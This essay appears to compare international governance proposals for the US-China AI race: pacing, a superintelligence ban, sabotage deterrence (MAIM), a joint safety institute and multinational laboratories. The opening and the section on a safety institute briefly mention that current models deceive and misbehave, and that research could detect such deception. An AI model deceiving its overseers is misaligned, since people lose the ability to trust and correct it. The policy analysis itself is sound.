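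In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains why he supports a slowdown now but saw little sense in one in 2023. The models of 2023 could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so he thinks studying them to learn about alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, a year's delay is worth much more shortly before superintelligence than it would have been earlier.

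He proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the same access as its own employees. Some countries' bank regulators already place supervisors inside banks in this way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check that the other side complies.

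The first step is already proving difficult. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies are letting evaluators in but not showing them everything an employee would see, because they want to protect their trade secrets. If American companies won't give American evaluators full access, they will be much less willing to give access to Chinese ones.

Under the third step, Washington would ask Beijing to slow down while still trying to widen its own lead. Amodei wants to keep export controls during the talks, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wants better protection against model theft and distillation. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called his essay an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", in a passage Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the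 Hardest Test*. Roussel and colleagues' model suggests that a country far behind has the least reason to join a slowdown. Washington could offer Beijing access to the finished models, a step towards what Goldstein and Salib want.

### A speed limit for AI that builds AI

In November Amodei turned his plan into an outline for American legislation. Its most unusual provision would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Regulators could extend the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

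The wait makes the most difference when AI is improving fastest. Suppose a company needs each finished model to build the next. If building a model takes six months, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle to nine months. If AI gets so good at research that building one takes a week, the same wait lengthens the cycle to about 14 weeks, and the company can build fewer than four models a year instead of 52. With the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out, the company could still build 17 a year.

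Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks even the longer wait allows progress that is "too fast", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Three generations in a year, each twice as capable as the last, would make AI eight times as capable. The wait would prevent a runaway jump in a few weeks, but safety researchers would still have to hurry.

Other critics don't trust Anthropic to set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei's company is winning the commercial race and doubts that the industry should police itself. Amodei agrees that self-regulation isn't enough, but Charlie Bullock of LawAI challenged him to prove it. Bullock says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had supported would have overridden some state laws and allowed the government to block dangerous models only in extreme cases. Binding rules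 in the US also matter for talks with China, because a Chinese account linked to state media has said serious discussions could begin once safety rules bind American companies.

Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would welcome a pause if every relevant country joined it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. Only the first reason concerns the race. If his objection depends on it, reliable inspections in China should change his mind, but if the other two reasons are enough by themselves, he would keep building even if China stopped.

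### Waiting until 2040

The AI Futures Project proposes a much slower pace. Its *AI 2040* describes Plan A, a US-China deal that would delay superintelligence until 2040.

Two of its researchers, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, criticized Amodei's proposal on the day it came out. They argue that regulators can't safely approve models one at a time, because nobody knows how to reliably predict what a model might do later. Official approval could give companies a reputation for safety that they haven't earned. A long delay avoids some of these judgements, since governments don't have to certify each model if nobody is building anything close to superintelligence.

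But a longer deal has more chances to break down. By 2040 the United States will have had at least three more presidential elections, and years of progress in algorithms could have made secret projects smaller. A two-year deal could end before either becomes a serious problem, though it would leave much less time for safety research.

### Threats of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They propose to keep the peace without asking the two countries to trust each other. If either country saw the other making a bid for dominance through AI, it could sabotage the project. Both would expect this, so neither would make the bid. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

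A country would escalate its sabotage only as far as necessary. It would first spy on the project, then secretly interfere with its training runs, then openly attack its power supply or cooling with cyberweapons, and bomb the data centres only if everything else failed. Hendrycks and his co-authors advise governments to make these threats clear in advance and to put data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also suggest that countries let each other see enough of their projects to avoid attacking by mistake.

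Katzke and Futerman start from the same danger, that the trailing country might attack, and conclude that racing is reckless. Hendrycks and his co-authors think a predictable threat can prevent the race. Goldstein and Salib are doubtful, calling it "hotly contested" whether a country could use force to disable its rival's AI without starting a full-scale war.

Sabotage also has to be very reliable if dominating the world is worth as much as people fear. Suppose it is worth 100 to a government, and a failed attempt is worth −20. If sabotage works 80% of the time, an attempt is worth 20 − 16 = 4 on average, so the government still gains by trying. Sabotage has to work more than 83% of the time to deter the government, or more than 98% if dominating the world is worth 1,000. Retaliation could make failure worse, but it would also make a wider war more likely.

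Each country also has to know when to carry out its threat. This is harder to judge with AI than with nuclear missiles, because a launch is a clear event while AI improves gradually. Amodei wrote in September that AI was already beginning to build its own successors across the industry. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider such automated progress especially dangerous, yet Beijing reacted publicly in 2026 by complaining about containment and agreeing to talks. Either Beijing didn't see a bid for dominance, or it saw no point in responding with force. If Americans can't tell which, they don't know what actions would lead Beijing to carry out its threat.

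### Sharing only the safety research

The two countries could also run a joint institute that studies how to control AI but doesn't build frontier models. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) is a good precedent. Scientific organizations from 12 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, founded it in October 1972 and put it in a palace outside Vienna. Howard Raiffa, an American game theorist, was its first director, and Jermen Gvishiani, a Soviet official, chaired its council.

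IIASA worked on problems both sides shared, such as energy and pollution. Its computer model of acid rain later helped European governments negotiate a 1994 agreement to cut sulphur emissions. Because IIASA's members were scientific bodies rather than governments, East and West Germans could both take part before their states had fully recognized each other.

The institute was useful, but it didn't stop the arms race, and it wasn't safe from politics. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration ended US government funding for it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences took over the US membership and raised private money so American researchers could stay.

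An AI version could develop ways to detect deception in models, test whether safeguards work and investigate accidents. China already does some of this work. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 language models for seven kinds of serious risk.

Safety researchers would want to study the most capable models, which neither government wants to share. The institute could begin with Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which are only months behind the best American ones and can be downloaded by anyone. A few dangers might appear only in the newest models, though. Some safety methods also make AI more useful, so the two governments would still argue about what to publish.

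### A laboratory for many countries

A joint laboratory could also have more than two owners. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) warns that other countries may have little say over AI if the United States and China set the pace. Some of these countries also have a lot to contribute, such as the Netherlands and Taiwan, whose companies make advanced chips possible.

People use "CERN for AI" to describe very different plans, from shared computers for European scientists to a single world laboratory for AGI. CERN began with 12 European members in 1954 and a modest accelerator in 1957, and added bigger machines as its members gained confidence. Its founding convention excludes military work and requires it to publish its results. But OpenSeek is supposed to preserve the military balance between its two owners, and a laboratory that built superintelligence could hardly publish everything.

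In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a much stricter version, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). MAGIC would be the only organization allowed to build advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else, enforce the ban by limiting compute, and share the benefits.

OpenSeek can't be careful for long if a company outside it keeps racing. MAGIC avoids this problem because the ban leaves it with no lawful competitors, so it can take as long as it likes. But its members have to trust one another and also catch anybody outside the laboratory who breaks the ban. MAGIC's monopoly would also give whoever controlled it enormous power.

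More members also make decisions harder. If ten governments each had a veto and each independently objected to one safe model in ten, together they would block 65% of safe models, compared with 19% for two governments. A majority vote would be quicker, but the US and China would probably refuse to join a laboratory in which other countries could outvote them on superintelligence.

### How the proposals compare

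| Proposal | Does it shrink the gain from being first? | How much trust and checking does it need? | Does it keep AI's civilian benefits? | Does it leave room to slow down? | Can it start small? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint US-China laboratory | Yes, while it has the best model | A great deal | Yes | Only if outside rivals slow down too | Hardly |
| Ban on superintelligence | No, a lone cheater could win everything | A great deal | Today's AI yes, the rest perhaps much later | Yes | Partly, through national laws |
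| Pacing | Not by itself | Some at first, more as the limits tighten | Yes, but later | Yes | Yes |
| Threats of sabotage | Yes, if sabotage works | Little trust, but very good intelligence | Mostly | A little | Parts of it exist already |
| Joint safety institute | No | Little | Yes | Indirectly | Yes |
| Multinational laboratory | Yes, for its members | A great deal | Yes, if members share fairly | Yes for MAGIC, otherwise as for OpenSeek | Yes for a research centre, no for MAGIC |

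A ban on superintelligence is a poor way to reduce a country's temptation to race on its own. A country that cheats successfully while everyone else has stopped is almost certain to come first, compared with about an even chance in an open race between equals. The ban works only if would-be cheaters expect to be caught in time or fear what they would build.

The joint laboratory can't start small because its purpose is to make the best model in the world. If OpenAI and DeepSeek opened a shared office and built a second-rate model there, both countries would still have the same reason to race with their best models. The two sides might get to know each other, but they could do that through a safety institute with much less risk. Pacing can start small, with one company waiting 14 days, and each further step can be small enough to reverse if the other side doesn't follow.

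A safety institute makes it easier for companies to slow down, although it does not slow them down by itself. It speeds up safety research, which reduces what companies give up by slowing down, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### Whether disarmament is a "nonstarter"

Goldstein and Salib's objection to disarmament is strongest against a permanent ban. If scientists never agree that superintelligence is safe, or the public never accepts it, people will miss the cures and inventions that only superintelligence could have produced. The size of that loss depends on what weaker AI can do. The Future of Life Institute thinks AI tools can solve many of our problems without superintelligence, while Goldstein and Salib expect the most important advances to come from frontier models.

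Pacing only delays those benefits, though the delay matters to anyone who is ill now. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent one in ten of those deaths, a two-year delay would lead to 12 million deaths that could have been prevented.

But people want the delay because a rushed superintelligence might kill everyone. With eight billion people alive, a two-year delay saves more lives than it loses if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 0.15 percentage points. For a ten-year delay, the threshold is 0.75 points. These calculations leave out future generations and everything AI could do besides preventing deaths. Still, someone who takes a 10% chance of extinction seriously could reject a two-year delay on these grounds only if they thought the extra time was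 almost useless for safety. So the "nonstarter" argument doesn't rule out pacing.

Goldstein and Salib would probably reply that once a slowdown ends, one country will still reach superintelligence first, and the other will still have a reason to attack before that happens. A joint laboratory would instead give both countries the same model, so neither would need to fear the other getting there first. They could add that a promise to go slowly is hard to believe for the same reason as a promise to share, since either country could secretly go faster.

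The first part of this reply is strong, especially against Amodei's version, in which America slows down but intends to stay ahead. The second part also applies to OpenSeek, since either partner could cheat at home. A broken promise would also do more harm under OpenSeek. If China left, it would take America's best model with it, whereas if China secretly exceeded an agreed speed limit, America would lose some of its lead.

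Pacing could also come before a joint laboratory. Two years of slower progress would give engineers time to turn today's small verification pilots into working systems, and each government would learn whether the other keeps its smaller promises. If they still feared the end of the race, they would then be much better placed to build OpenSeek than they are now.
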